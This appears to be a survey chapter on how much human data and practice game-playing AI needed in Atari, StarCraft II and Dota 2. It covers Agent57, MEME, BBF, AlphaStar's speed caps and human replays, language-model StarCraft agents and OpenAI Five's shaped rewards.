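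DQN had never needed human data, but researchers later used such data for the games where DQN failed. In 2018, one group trained a system on YouTube videos of people playing hard exploration games, and another used human demonstrations to train a system that played consistently well across Atari games. In 2020, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues wrote that no earlier algorithm had made significant progress on the hard games without either using human demonstrations or getting worse at the other games.

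Researchers then found other ways for agents to explore. Go-Explore, a project begun in 2019, also beat the human score across the Atari games. But its designers had replaced one kind of human help with another, because it depended on a method of simplifying the screen that was highly specific to Atari, as Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*.

DeepMind's Never Give Up, the basis for Agent57, instead rewarded the system for reaching unfamiliar situations. It calculated a novelty reward at each step:

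novelty reward = r_episode · min(max(α, 1), 5)

The first factor, r_episode, is high when the current screen differs from those seen earlier in the same attempt, and it fades quickly. The second, α, measures how unfamiliar the screen is relative to everything seen in training, and it fades slowly. If a new room gives an r_episode of 0.5 and an α of 3, the novelty reward is 1.5. After the system has visited the room in hundreds of attempts, α falls to 1 or below and the same visit earns 0.5. The system adds this reward, multiplied by a weight β, to the game's own points, so it has something to learn from long before it finds a key.

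Learning without human demonstrations took a lot of practice. Agent57 passed the human score in Montezuma's Revenge, one of the last six games where it did so, after more than 5 billion frames, or over two and a half years of continuous play. MEME later needed at most 390 million frames.

Lintunen and Machado reduced this further with Wayfarer, which learns its own skills. One of its networks looks for features of the game that change slowly and depend on the system's actions, such as which part of the pyramid the character is in. Wayfarer trains two skills for each feature, one to increase it and one to decrease it, and can then choose a skill instead of a single joystick action. In one run, a skill learned in the first room moved the character right and down a ladder, and did the same in rooms the system had not yet visited. Wayfarer can reach the first key with a handful of such choices.

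Wayfarer trained without human data for 200 million frames, the same number as DQN. Its median score over five runs was 5,108, above the tester's 4,753, though its mean was only 4,187 because results varied between runs. It played under stricter conditions than DQN, since the simulator sometimes repeated its previous action at random and did not signal when it had lost a life. But Wayfarer doesn't match the breadth of Agent57 or MEME. With the same settings, it failed to get a positive score in Pitfall!, another exploration game.

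### Agent57 and MEME: all 57 games

Exploration was one of two problems that kept earlier systems from passing the human score in every game. The other was working out which of many actions had caused a much later result. In Skiing, the player loses five seconds for each missed gate, but the penalty arrives only at the end of the run. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% of its value, so the penalty for an early mistake has almost no effect. A factor of 0.9999 raises that share to about 90%. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues found that the higher factor let an earlier DeepMind system beat the human score at Skiing, but made the system very unstable when they used that factor for all the games.

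Agent57 trained 32 policies at once, each with its own discount factor and its own weight on novelty. A controller tracked each policy's score and gave more playing time to the best ones, while still trying the others. In Skiing, the controller soon settled on a high discount factor. In some other games, it began with policies that explored a lot and moved towards ones that collected points. Agent57 also used separate networks to estimate the value of novelty and of game points, because a large novelty reward could otherwise mask the points.

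Agent57 passed the human score in 51 games within its first 5 billion frames. The other six took much longer, up to 78 billion frames for Skiing. The high discount factor made results vary more from run to run, so the system needed more runs to learn.

Kapturowski and colleagues built MEME from Agent57 to surpass human scores in the same 57 Atari games with less play. It did so within 390 million frames, one 200th of Agent57's total. The reduction ranged from 9-fold in Road Runner to 721-fold in Skiing, with a median of 35-fold.

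Several changes let MEME learn more from each stretch of play:

- Agent57 trained only the policy that had collected the data. MEME used the same data to train all 32.
- MEME calculated its targets with the current network instead of an older copy, so new discoveries spread faster. To keep this stable, it skipped an example if the current network's estimate had already moved far from the older copy's and the update would push it further away.
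- It replayed each stored sample about six times on average.
- When learning from old play, it took more account of the rewards that came later, even where its current policy would have acted slightly differently.
- It trained a separate part of the network to imitate its own recent choices, which smoothed out sudden changes of policy.

In ablations on eight games, going back to the older copy for the targets and dropping the stability rule did the most damage.

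After 1 billion frames, MEME's median score was 1,185%, against 1,933% for Agent57 after 90 billion. The 200-fold saving therefore applies to passing the human score, not to reaching the highest scores. Kapturowski and colleagues also tuned MEME's settings on eight games that included Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Skiing, and trained a separate copy for each game. Even so, a later system did everything Agent57 was built to do with far less play, which meets the test for "removed". On its slowest game, MEME still needed about 900 times as much practice as the testers had.

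### Playing well after two hours

In 2019 Kaiser and colleagues proposed a benchmark that limits a system to 100,000 decisions, or 400,000 frames, in each of 26 games. This is 1.85 hours of play per game, about as much practice as the testers had. Such a short limit favours games in which points are easy to find. Kapturowski and colleagues objected that it encourages researchers to focus on those games, and doubted that a system could solve some of the others from scratch in so little time.

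Some early gains came from changing the settings of existing methods. Rainbow, a 2017 successor to DQN, became more than ten times as sample-efficient on this kind of test when researchers made it learn from its stored play more often. Dorner cites a version that used 32 times as much compute per sample. Later methods combined this more frequent learning with three other ideas.

A system can learn a model of the game, then look ahead with it, as MuZero does, or practise inside it. EfficientZero adapted MuZero to the two-hour budget. Its successor, EfficientZero V2, runs a tree search before every action and held the record on the benchmark in 2025, according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025). Training and searching a model takes compute, and errors in the model can lead the system to choose bad actions.

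**Self-supervised prediction.** BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") has no such search, but it trains its network to predict its own internal description of future frames. The network can then learn from every moment of play, even when the score doesn't change. This matters most early in training, when rewards are rare.

**Larger networks with resets.** BBF's network has about 39 million parameters and is much wider and deeper than those of earlier systems without a learned model. A large network can overfit to a small amount of play, especially when it trains on the same play many times. BBF therefore periodically resets part of the network and retrains on the stored play.

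BBF performs best with eight updates per decision, 32 times DQN's rate. Over 100,000 decisions, that makes 800,000 updates, far fewer than the 12.5 million DQN made over 50 million decisions, although each BBF update takes more computation.

*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) examines why frequent replay can go wrong. Suppose the system repeatedly learns from a move that earned a point. Raising the value of that action on one screen also raises it on the next, because the two screens look alike. The learning target includes the next screen's value, so it rises too, as if the system would repeat the action and earn another point. In the worst case, the value climbs towards r/(1 − γ), which is 100 for a reward r of one point and a discount factor γ of 0.99. Heavy replay also makes a few parameters grow much larger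 than the rest, and the network becomes slower to adapt.

The method in this paper breaks the loop by forbidding the target from assuming a repeat of any action that has just earned points. It also trains several networks that check one another's choices, and resets a layer when its largest parameters grow too dominant. The results on the 26 games were close to BBF's:

| | BBF | 2026 method |
|---|---|---|
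| Interquartile mean | 1.045 | 1.070 |
| Median | 0.917 | 1.045 |
| Mean | 2.247 | 1.799 |
| Games above the human score | 12 | 14 |

The comparison leaves out EfficientZero and EfficientZero V2, so it doesn't show which method is best. After two hours of play, a typical result is about level with the testers', but the better of the two methods compared still falls short of them in 12 of the 26 games. The benchmark also omits Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Skiing. AI still needs superhuman amounts of practice for some Atari games, but not all.

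Further gains in sample efficiency have required much more compute. Feigenbaum and colleagues averaged the estimates of five copies of BBF to reduce errors. With two updates per decision, this raised the interquartile mean from 0.84 to 0.96 but took about eight times as much compute. A single network of roughly the same total size took 14 times as much and scored 0.72, worse than the original. They did not run their method at BBF's best setting of eight updates, so their 0.96 is not a record.

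Systems given slightly more playing time do much better than DQN did. After 10 million frames, or just under two days of play, DQN had a median score of 12%, Rainbow 40% and DreamerV3 125%, according to *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026).

### How fast sample efficiency improved

Comparisons between two systems depend heavily on the pair chosen. In a 2021 study, Dorner instead estimated a trend from the training curves in published papers. He read off how many frames each system had needed to match an older system's median score across the 57 games. For each publication date, he recorded the best efficiency achieved so far, then fitted an exponential curve to these points. Papers that set no record still counted, which meant long periods without progress slowed the estimated trend.

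Dorner estimated that the amount of play needed to match DQN's score halved every 11 months, which would reduce it to a tenth in about three years. For the scores of three of DQN's successors, the estimated halving times were 10, 15 and 18 months, and were longer for the stronger systems. In simulated control tasks, the estimates ranged from 5 to 24 months when the system received the exact positions of the virtual body's parts, and from 4 to 9 months when it learned from images.

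Over the same period, the most ambitious, record-setting projects increased their play per game 450-fold, from 200 million frames to 90 billion, even as researchers were learning to manage with less. Dorner attributes most of the efficiency gains to methods that can learn from the same stored play several times, along with better exploration and, in the control tasks, learned models.

The trend was uneven. There was almost no progress on Atari in 2016, and the efficiency record at the end of the study dated from 2018. The data also had several weaknesses:

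- Published training curves often stayed below the scores that the same papers reported. The gap was unusually large for DQN, which may make later progress look faster than it was.
- Dorner could not retune the older systems to learn quickly. Their designers had mostly aimed for high final scores, so some of the apparent progress may reflect a change of goal.
- MuZero is missing because Dorner could not obtain its training curves, though it reached a median of 731% after 200 million frames. Including it might have shortened the doubling times.
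- The median says little about the hardest games, which many systems failed to learn at all.
- The figures count only the play used to train the final system, and leave out all the play that went into developing it.

Dorner also warned against extending the curves. In one control task, the trend implied that a system would learn to walk from a single sample within six and a half years.

BBF used a 500th of DQN's frames and appeared just over eight years after DQN's 2015 paper, so sample efficiency doubled about every 11 months. This matches Dorner's estimate for DQN, but the calculation treats the two systems as equally good and uses a set of 26 games that leaves out the hardest. MEME needed a 200th of Agent57's play to pass the human score in all 57 games and appeared only two and a half years later, so efficiency on that measure doubled about every four months. Agent57's designers had not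 tried to limit how much it played, which left more waste to remove.

### Atari in real time

All of these systems had another advantage over the testers. Unlike a real console, the simulator pauses the game while a program chooses its action, so even a slow program never reacts late.

Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Atari*, removed this advantage by building a robot that plays with an unmodified Atari joystick. A camera films a small screen showing the game at 60 frames per second, a desktop computer chooses an action, and three motors move the stick and press the button. The screen also displays coded patterns beside the game, which the system reads to detect when it has won or lost points. The parts cost less than $1,000.

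The equipment takes about 165 milliseconds, or ten frames of the game, to move the joystick after a change on the screen. Javed and colleagues describe this delay as comparable to human reaction times, and it excludes the time the network needs to choose an action. The system must therefore learn to act on an outdated picture.

The system learned six games, including Pong, Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man, from scratch with the same settings. The researchers ran each game at least four times, for five and a half hours each time. Performance improved in all six games, and results were similar across runs. The experiments took about 145 hours in total and ran without human intervention.

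The system's skills were closely tied to its equipment. Trained systems did worse in all six games when Javed and colleagues moved them to a second robot of the same design. In Pong, the paddle moved the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. The researchers continued training on the new robot in two games, and the scores in both recovered at least partly.

The experiment shows that a system can learn Atari games within hours, with a human-like delay and without the simulator pausing for it. It does not show that such a system can match the testers, because Javed and colleagues averaged the reward over all of training, including the poor early play, and did not report human-normalised scores.

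## StarCraft II: slower actions, but human replays kept

In StarCraft II, a strategy game published by Blizzard Entertainment, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and fight in real time on a map that neither can fully see. Each plays one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. Players must plan their economy minutes ahead while controlling dozens of units in battle, so fast and accurate commands matter as well as good decisions.

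Critics of DeepMind's AlphaStar objected mainly to how fast it acted, and DeepMind slowed it down within a year. DeepMind continued to use human games to develop it.

### Ten wins and one loss

In private matches in December 2018, AlphaStar beat the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 and, a week later, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. DeepMind revealed the results on 24 January 2019. That day MaNa won a live game against a modified version, which made AlphaStar's record 10–1.

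AlphaStar could play only Protoss against Protoss and had trained on a single map, according to DeepMind's January announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019). TLO normally played Zerg, so he was using his second-best race, while MaNa was among the ten strongest Protoss players. The two men faced a different agent in each of their 11 games, according to Korzekwa (2019) in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, so neither could use one game to study his next opponent.

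The game sent AlphaStar a list of units with their positions, health and other properties instead of a screen image, and AlphaStar returned commands that named units and coordinates. Both sides played under the "fog of war", which hides any area that a player's own units can't see. But the professionals had to move a camera to inspect different parts of the map, while AlphaStar received everything visible at once. This saved it actions and made it easier to control units in several places.

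After the private matches, DeepMind trained a version that had to choose where to look and could act only there. On the company's internal leaderboard, this version was almost as strong as an agent that could see the whole map. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking, quicker reactions or its view of the map. MaNa then beat a prototype of the camera version in the live game.

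A single loss has several possible explanations. The prototype had trained for seven days, half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December, and agents with that little training had lost 94% of their games against the December agents. Korzekwa also noticed that the camera version struggled with events on opposite sides of the map. MaNa also found and repeatedly exploited an obvious flaw in how the prototype managed its units. Korzekwa thought the camera and the short training mattered most, but could not rule out that the December agents had the same flaw. DeepMind's leaderboard could not settle the question, because it rated agents on their games against one another, and a weakness that no agent exploits does not lower any agent's rating.

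### Why average clicking speed misleads

On average, AlphaStar acted more slowly than both professionals. DeepMind reported that it averaged 277 actions per minute (APM) across the matches, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and that its delay between observation and action averaged 350 milliseconds. Five days later, DeepMind clarified that rapid-fire hotkeys had inflated TLO's figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

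Korzekwa examined the recordings to see what the actions were. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute and MaNa averaged 270. In each player's busiest five seconds, AlphaStar's rate was 495 and MaNa's was 615. MaNa reached his peak early in the game, when he was switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders. AlphaStar's peak came during the battle that probably decided the game, when it kept its army bunched together, concentrated fire on the most vulnerable enemies and used special abilities to lift other enemies off the ground.

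Wasted commands can make up much of a human player's average actions per minute (APM). Korzekwa tested this by adding pointless clicks while playing a game himself. His average rose from 50 to 130 APM, and he played about as well as before.

Korzekwa measured peak actions per minute (APM) over five-second periods in 15 recorded games between professionals. Players often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat, but their combat peaks were usually between 200 and 350. He found no clear combat peak above 400 to 450 once he discounted repeated clicks and orders to the player's base. One player won with a combat peak of only 215. AlphaStar's lowest combat peak in a win over MaNa was just under 500. It exceeded 400 APM for five seconds 14 times and exceeded 500 APM for more than five seconds six times.

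AlphaStar's commands were also more accurate. A person has to click on a small moving unit with a mouse, whereas AlphaStar identified the unit directly and could not misclick. AlphaStar would therefore still have had an advantage with the same number of actions as a human player.

Korzekwa concluded that the speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match against MaNa. He was cautious about claiming more because he had judged by eye which moments counted as combat, was not an expert player, and used software that could misplace events by a few seconds.

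AlphaStar's defenders can reasonably argue that some of its advantage in battle came from deciding faster, which is part of skill at StarCraft. MaNa's idle switching shows that his fingers could move faster than he could find useful things to do. But faster decisions don't explain AlphaStar's perfect aim, or show that it planned better than MaNa, as DeepMind had claimed.

### A slower version reaches Grandmaster

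In July 2019 DeepMind and Blizzard announced that a new version of AlphaStar would play anonymously on Battle.net, Blizzard's online matchmaking service, against European players who had agreed to take part. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reported the results in *Nature* that October. The new version played all three races, with a separate network for each. Its Blizzard ratings were 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. All three were in Grandmaster, the top league, and above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players.

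The new version had to use a camera. It could not see some details of enemy units outside the camera's view, and it could place buildings only within that view. It took about 110 milliseconds to respond to what it observed. It also decided in advance when to observe the game again. The wait averaged 370 milliseconds but sometimes lasted several seconds, so the system could react late to a surprise attack.

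DeepMind also capped AlphaStar's actions at 22 in any five seconds, which allows 22 × 12 = 264 actions per minute (APM). The game counts actions differently, so this figure can't be compared directly with MaNa's 390. According to a footnote in DeepMind's October 2019 post, also titled *AlphaStar*, one agent action can include selecting some units, choosing an ability and choosing a target, which the game may count as three actions. The cap could therefore allow up to 792 APM by the game's count. However, moving the camera uses one of the 22 actions and adds nothing to the game's count. The cap limits only the total for each five seconds, so faster bursts within that time remained possible.

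Vinyals and colleagues compared AlphaStar with its human opponents using the game's measure of effective actions per minute:

| Race | AlphaStar, average | Humans, average | AlphaStar, highest | Humans, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 183 | 174 | 571 | 873 |
| Protoss | 187 | 165 | 587 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | 211 | 205 | 823 | 4,166 |

The averages are close, and AlphaStar's peaks are much lower. But the human peaks, which reach 4,166 APM, are a poor standard for comparison. Korzekwa points out that holding down a key can register thousands of commands a minute, so a high count doesn't mean the player made that many separate decisions. Better evidence comes from recordings that players posted after games against opponents they believed to be AlphaStar. In those Korzekwa checked, the peaks were no higher than 380 APM and did not occur in combat.

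DeepMind also tested how much speed AlphaStar needed by training agents under different caps on their actions. An agent with the normal cap scored 1,540 on an internal rating scale. Halving the cap barely changed the rating, to 1,536, but a quarter of the cap gave 1,419 and a tenth gave 1,145. Raising the limit also lowered the rating, to 1,411 with double the cap and 1,392 with no cap. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that faster agents may have spent their training perfecting battle control instead of learning varied strategies. These agents played only other agents, on one map and with one race, so the test does not show how much extra speed would help against a person.

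AlphaStar kept some advantages over human players. It received lists of units instead of an image and could select units anywhere on the map. It could also aim outside the camera's view more accurately than a person, though it aimed less accurately within it. TLO thought its control was precise but not superhuman, and that the match was fair. He had advised DeepMind on the limits and co-written the paper, so his opinion was not independent.

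Nor did the slower version show that it could repeat the 5–0 wins. It never had a rematch with TLO or MaNa, but the paper's formula for the chance of winning a game allows a rough comparison:

chance of winning ≈ Φ((own rating − opponent's rating) / 568)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so equal ratings give a 50% chance of winning. Vinyals and colleagues estimated TLO's rating at 6,334 from his 200 most recent games. Against a player with that rating, the formula gives AlphaStar about a 46% chance of winning with Protoss, 31% with Terran and 19% with Zerg. AlphaStar can therefore play at Grandmaster level without a speed advantage, but whether it can beat top professionals at this speed remains untested.

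DeepMind also trained each agent in the second version on 32 of Google's TPU chips for 44 days, compared with 16 chips for 14 days in the January version, which is about six times as many chip-days. The second version's rating came from only 30 games per race in the final test, against opponents who did not know they were playing AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues note that this does not measure how well AlphaStar would do against someone who played it repeatedly. In the recordings Korzekwa saw, the player suspected to be AlphaStar sometimes blocked the entrance to its own base with buildings or persisted with a failing plan.

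### Three uses of human games

DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to copy people, using 971,000 replays (recordings of every command in a game) from players in the top 22%. It then trained AlphaStar further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. The resulting agents were better than 84% of ranked players before doing any reinforcement learning.

Human games continued to guide training after that. During reinforcement learning, AlphaStar received a penalty whenever its choices drifted away from those of the agent that copied people. The penalty used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. One form of it is:

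Σ p(a) · log[p(a) / q(a)]

Here p(a) is the probability that the current policy gives to action a, and q(a) is the probability under the human-like policy. Suppose the human-like policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A current policy of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has a divergence of about 0.05, while one of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 has a divergence of about 1.37. AlphaStar could still adopt an unusual action if doing so won enough extra games to outweigh the penalty.

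The third use was to make AlphaStar practise particular human strategies. From each replay, DeepMind extracted the build order, meaning the first 20 buildings and units the player constructed, and a list of everything the player made during the game. In some training games, AlphaStar received one of these summaries and earned extra reward for following it, a form of reward shaping based on human data. For build orders, the reward depended on the edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into another. If the human built a Pylon, a Gateway, a Cybernetics Core and a Nexus, and AlphaStar left out the Core, the edit distance was one. In the Battle.net games, AlphaStar chose its own strategy.

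Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of these techniques by adding them one at a time. The ratings below are on a scale where a bot that never acts scores 0:

| Agent | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| The game's built-in "very easy" AI | 418 |
| The game's built-in "elite" AI | 603 |
| Copying humans only | 936 |
| Copying, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
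| The same, with the penalty for drifting | 1,400 |
| The same, with human build orders as well | 1,540 |

Without human data, AlphaStar was worse than the game's easiest opponent. When training started from a copy of human play, reinforcement learning added only 84 points. Most of the later gain came after DeepMind added the penalty that kept AlphaStar close to human play. Human games were useful throughout training in StarCraft, whereas AlphaGo Zero had learned Go without them.

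The experiment was limited to one race on one map, and each agent trained for 10 billion steps, far fewer than the final AlphaStar. A system without human data might do better with more training or a different method. The order in which DeepMind added the techniques may also affect how much each appears to contribute.

### Why exploration fails without them

AlphaStar had about 10^26 possible actions at each step and had to take thousands of actions before learning whether it had won. DeepMind wrote in its October post that without some prior knowledge there was "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies, even with strong self-play.

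Besides the number of actions, another problem is that training can discourage a good strategy before the agent learns to use it well. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries aircraft, it must first spend resources on the right buildings, and then it uses the aircraft badly because it has never practised with them. It loses more often, so training discourages it from using aircraft. A human build order guides the agent through these early losses, and the penalty for drifting from human play stops it from abandoning the strategy too soon.

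AlphaStar also chose its actions directly from its network, without the search that had replaced human moves as training data in Go. Looking ahead is far harder in StarCraft II, where much of the map is hidden and there are so many possible actions.

Hand-designed rewards can also guide exploration, and OpenAI Five, a system for the team game Dota 2, relied on them. AlphaStar's basic reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, so its guidance had to come from human games.

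### A league of opponents

StarCraft strategies can counter one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so DeepMind could not rely on training agents only against their latest copies. It trained them in a league that saved old versions as permanent opponents, with almost 900 saved by the end of training.

The league had three main agents, one for each race, trained to beat every opponent. It also had nine exploiters, trained to find weaknesses. Three main exploiters played against the main agents, while six league exploiters searched for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. An exploiter did not have to be good in general, because its attacks were useful if they forced the main agents to improve. DeepMind compares exploiters to friends who help a player practise against a particular strategy.

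For half of their games, the main agents met old versions, and difficult opponents came up more often. The chance of meeting opponent B was:

f(x_B) / Σ f(x_C), with f(x) = (1 − x)^p

Here x is the agent's chance of beating an opponent, the sum runs over all candidates C, and p controls how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. Suppose an agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, and p is 2. The values of f are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the agent plays them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games.

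Another 35% of the main agents' games were ordinary self-play. The remaining 15% were against past exploiters and old versions that the agent could no longer beat. If there were none, these games were also self-play.

In DeepMind's tests, an agent trained only by self-play was rated 1,519, close to the 1,540 of an agent that also played old versions. But the self-play agent's average win rate against whichever past version was hardest for it to beat was only 46%, compared with 71% for the other agent. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

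The league left AlphaStar just as dependent on human games. All of its agents started out imitating human players. DeepMind also reset the main exploiters to that starting point each time it saved a version of them, and sometimes did the same with the league exploiters. The resets gave both types of exploiter new chances to find a different attack.

### Learning from replays alone

Two full-game agents published in 2020, TStarBot-X and StarCraft Commander, were designed to train more efficiently. A later DeepMind project, *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023), kept the human data but dropped self-play. It trained agents only on recorded human games, with no practice in StarCraft itself. The data came from about 1.4 million games by players in the top 22%, or more than 30 years of play. One agent had to play all three races on ten maps.

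The simplest agent copied human actions. The better ones also learned to estimate, from the current situation, whether the human player would go on to win, and used that estimate to favour some human actions over others.

| Agent | Rating |
|---|---|
| The strongest built-in AI that does not cheat | 1,000 |
| Copying humans | 1,380 |
| Copying, then further training on top players' wins | 1,485 |
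| Best agent trained only on replays | 1,578 |
| AlphaStar's final *Nature* version | 2,968 |

These ratings use a different scale from those in the *Nature* paper. The best agent won 90% of its games against a version of AlphaStar's original copying agent trained on all three races. It was still rated nearly 1,400 points below the final AlphaStar, which used several orders of magnitude more compute and had a separate network for each race.

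More replays of the same kind would probably not close this gap. A copying agent trained on a tenth of the games did almost as well as one trained on all of them. There were too few games by players rated above 6,000, so training only on those lowered the agent's win rate against the built-in AI from 84% to 65%. The best results came from training on everyone's games first and then on the top players' wins.

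Mathieu and colleagues also tried the search method that had worked in Go. Their best agent, based on MuZero, used search to choose moves during a game. When they also used search during training, the agent soon settled on a few actions whose value it greatly overestimated. In Go, self-play corrects such mistakes because the program tries the move and loses. An agent that learns only from recordings never gets this correction, so the result does not show that search would fail in StarCraft if the agent could also practise.

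AlphaStar needed human games to reach a good amateur standard and keep its strategies varied, and it needed play against other agents to advance from there to Grandmaster.

### Language models as planners

Recent StarCraft research has mostly turned to large language models, which can draw on general knowledge from text. Most agents built on them give high-level orders and leave the details to ordinary game code.

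*JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines two models. JEV, a fast model, chooses a command such as "build", "attack" or "wait" from a list, typically in 0.42 seconds. GPT-6, a slower language model, writes a plan about once per minute of game time, typically in 28 seconds. The plan sets goals for the economy and the army, and reserves resources for important purchases.

The researchers first tried JEV alone against level 2 of the built-in AI. JEV played for 20 minutes without winning or building a second base. A new base costs 400 minerals, but JEV kept buying cheaper things and its balance never rose above 335. With GPT-6 planning, the system saved for a second base within three minutes. It won all four of its games at levels 5 to 7, including two at level 7, the highest level at which the built-in AI does not cheat. It lost its only game at level 8, where its opponent had a vision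 advantage. The models cost about $3.71 per game.

JEV-Star needed no StarCraft training and issued at most about one command per second. But game code could turn a single attack command into 24 orders for individual units, so its command rate is no more comparable with human APM than AlphaStar's was. Its strengths were almost the reverse of the January AlphaStar's. It could sustain a long plan, but it won only 7 of 105 small battles in a separate test where it controlled each unit. Ma and colleagues caution that they changed other parts of the system when they added the planner, and that all the full games used one map and one pairing of races.

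Other language-model agents have played against the built-in AI. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) describes an agent that predicts the result of a proposed action and revises the action before taking it. This raised its win rate by 30%, 15% and 30% at levels 5, 6 and 7. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) introduced an agent that corrects its own plans and improves through further training.

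The built-in AI is a much lower standard than the one AlphaStar met. In January 2019 DeepMind rated the built-in AI's "elite" level at around gold, the third of the game's seven leagues, and AlphaStar's copying agent beat it in 95% of games before any reinforcement learning. Even the older StarCraft: Brood War remains difficult for language models when they have to write a program that plays it. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave models an hour to do this, and the best model's programs won 7% of their games against three leading programs written by people.

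### No AlphaStar Zero so far

No published agent appears to have reached AlphaStar's level from scratch as of late 2026. AlphaStar Unplugged depended entirely on human games. The language-model agents do not need replays, but their models learned from human writing, which probably includes StarCraft advice. These agents also have not shown Grandmaster play. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) says that no existing agent for high-level strategy in games like StarCraft II learns from its own play in a structured way. StarEvolve's further training makes that claim debatable, but StarEvolve is still far from learning the whole game through self-play.

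AlphaStar therefore counts as having kept human data. The evidence that it needed this data is strong for the method and training budget DeepMind tested, but there is weaker evidence that StarCraft agents need it in general. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent trained through self-play that ranked first among players of a simpler real-time strategy game, so hidden information and real-time play do not by themselves make human games necessary. But StarCraft adds hundreds of units, a vast choice of actions, and long chains of investment that help only if the player already knows how to use the result.

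## Dota 2 and League of Legends: reaction time and restricted rules

In Dota 2, two teams of five fight on a square map. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities, and collects gold and experience to make that hero stronger. Fog hides part of the map, as in StarCraft II. A team wins by destroying the ancient, the main building in the enemy base. A game usually lasts about 45 minutes.

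OpenAI built systems that learned Dota 2 without human replays, which AlphaStar had relied on. It also slowed the systems' reactions and lifted many of the special rules it had started with. But when its system beat the world champions in 2019, both teams could choose from only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

### One hero, then five

OpenAI began with one-on-one games, a format used in some tournaments. On 11 August 2017 its bot beat Dendi, a former world champion, on the main stage of The International, the biggest Dota 2 tournament of the year. In the days before that match, it had beaten two other leading professionals 10–0 and 6–0. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) reported that the bot had learned through self-play, without imitating people.

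Players at the tournament then played more than 1,000 games against the bot, trying to beat it any way they could. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), three kinds of trick worked. In one, players led the computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, on a chase around the map until dozens were following and the bot's defensive tower eventually fell. The bot played badly in situations so unlike those in its own games.

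OpenAI expected the five-player game to be much harder and named behaviour cloning as one place to start. It had already collected 5.8 million games between expert players. But OpenAI Five, its team-playing system introduced in June 2018 (OpenAI, 2018), started from random parameters and learned by self-play. It played 80% of its training games against the current version of itself and the rest against older versions.

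The system therefore used records of human games for only one small purpose. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) explains that the training games varied the items each hero bought, and that some of the substitutes came from statistics on what people usually buy.

### What stood in for human games

OpenAI Five made about 20,000 decisions in a typical game, so a single reward for winning would say little about which of them had helped. Members of the team who knew Dota 2 wrote a longer list of rewards at the start of the project and barely changed it afterwards. These are some of them:

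| Event | Reward | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Whole team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | Whole team |
| Destroying an outer tower | 2.25 | Whole team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | One hero |
| Gaining one point of experience | 0.002 | One hero |
| Dying | −1 | One hero |

Heroes grow so powerful that the last part of a game produces far more of these rewards than the first. To stop training from neglecting the early game, OpenAI shrank every reward except the one for winning as the game went on:

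adjusted reward = reward × 0.6^(minutes played / 10)

A hero that gains 500 gold in the first seconds earns a reward of 500 × 0.006 = 3. The same gold after 30 minutes earns 3 × 0.6³, or about 0.65. OpenAI also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's, so that the two teams could not both gain by leaving each other alone.

A further setting, which OpenAI called team spirit and wrote as τ, controlled how far the heroes shared their rewards:

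hero's reward = (1 − τ) · own reward + τ · team average

Suppose one hero earns a reward of 1 and its four teammates earn nothing, which makes the average 0.2. With τ at 0.3, that hero receives 0.76 and each teammate 0.06. With τ at 1, all five receive 0.2. OpenAI started with a low τ, which made it easier for each hero to learn the basics of fighting, and raised it during training.

Berner and colleagues ran a small experiment without the intermediate rewards. They rated their agents on a scale where random play scores 0 and a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. An agent rewarded only for the final result reached 155, compared with about 105 for a simple hand-written bot and 254 for the version that beat the champions. It also learned much more slowly than an agent with the full set of intermediate rewards. An earlier one-on-one agent with no intermediate rewards had trained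 about ten times as slowly and reached semi-professional level. Reward shaping clearly sped up learning, but OpenAI never ran the full-scale training that could show whether a champion-level team needs it.

Scripts chose the order in which heroes bought items and improved their abilities, decided which items to keep ready for use, and controlled the courier, a unit that carries purchases from the shop to the heroes. The paper's acknowledgements thank a writer of Dota 2 guides for builds, the players' term for these item orders.

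This helps explain why OpenAI did not need replays but DeepMind did. AlphaStar needed human build orders to learn investments whose benefits come late. OpenAI Five did not have to discover which purchases would help 20 minutes later, because people had scripted those choices.

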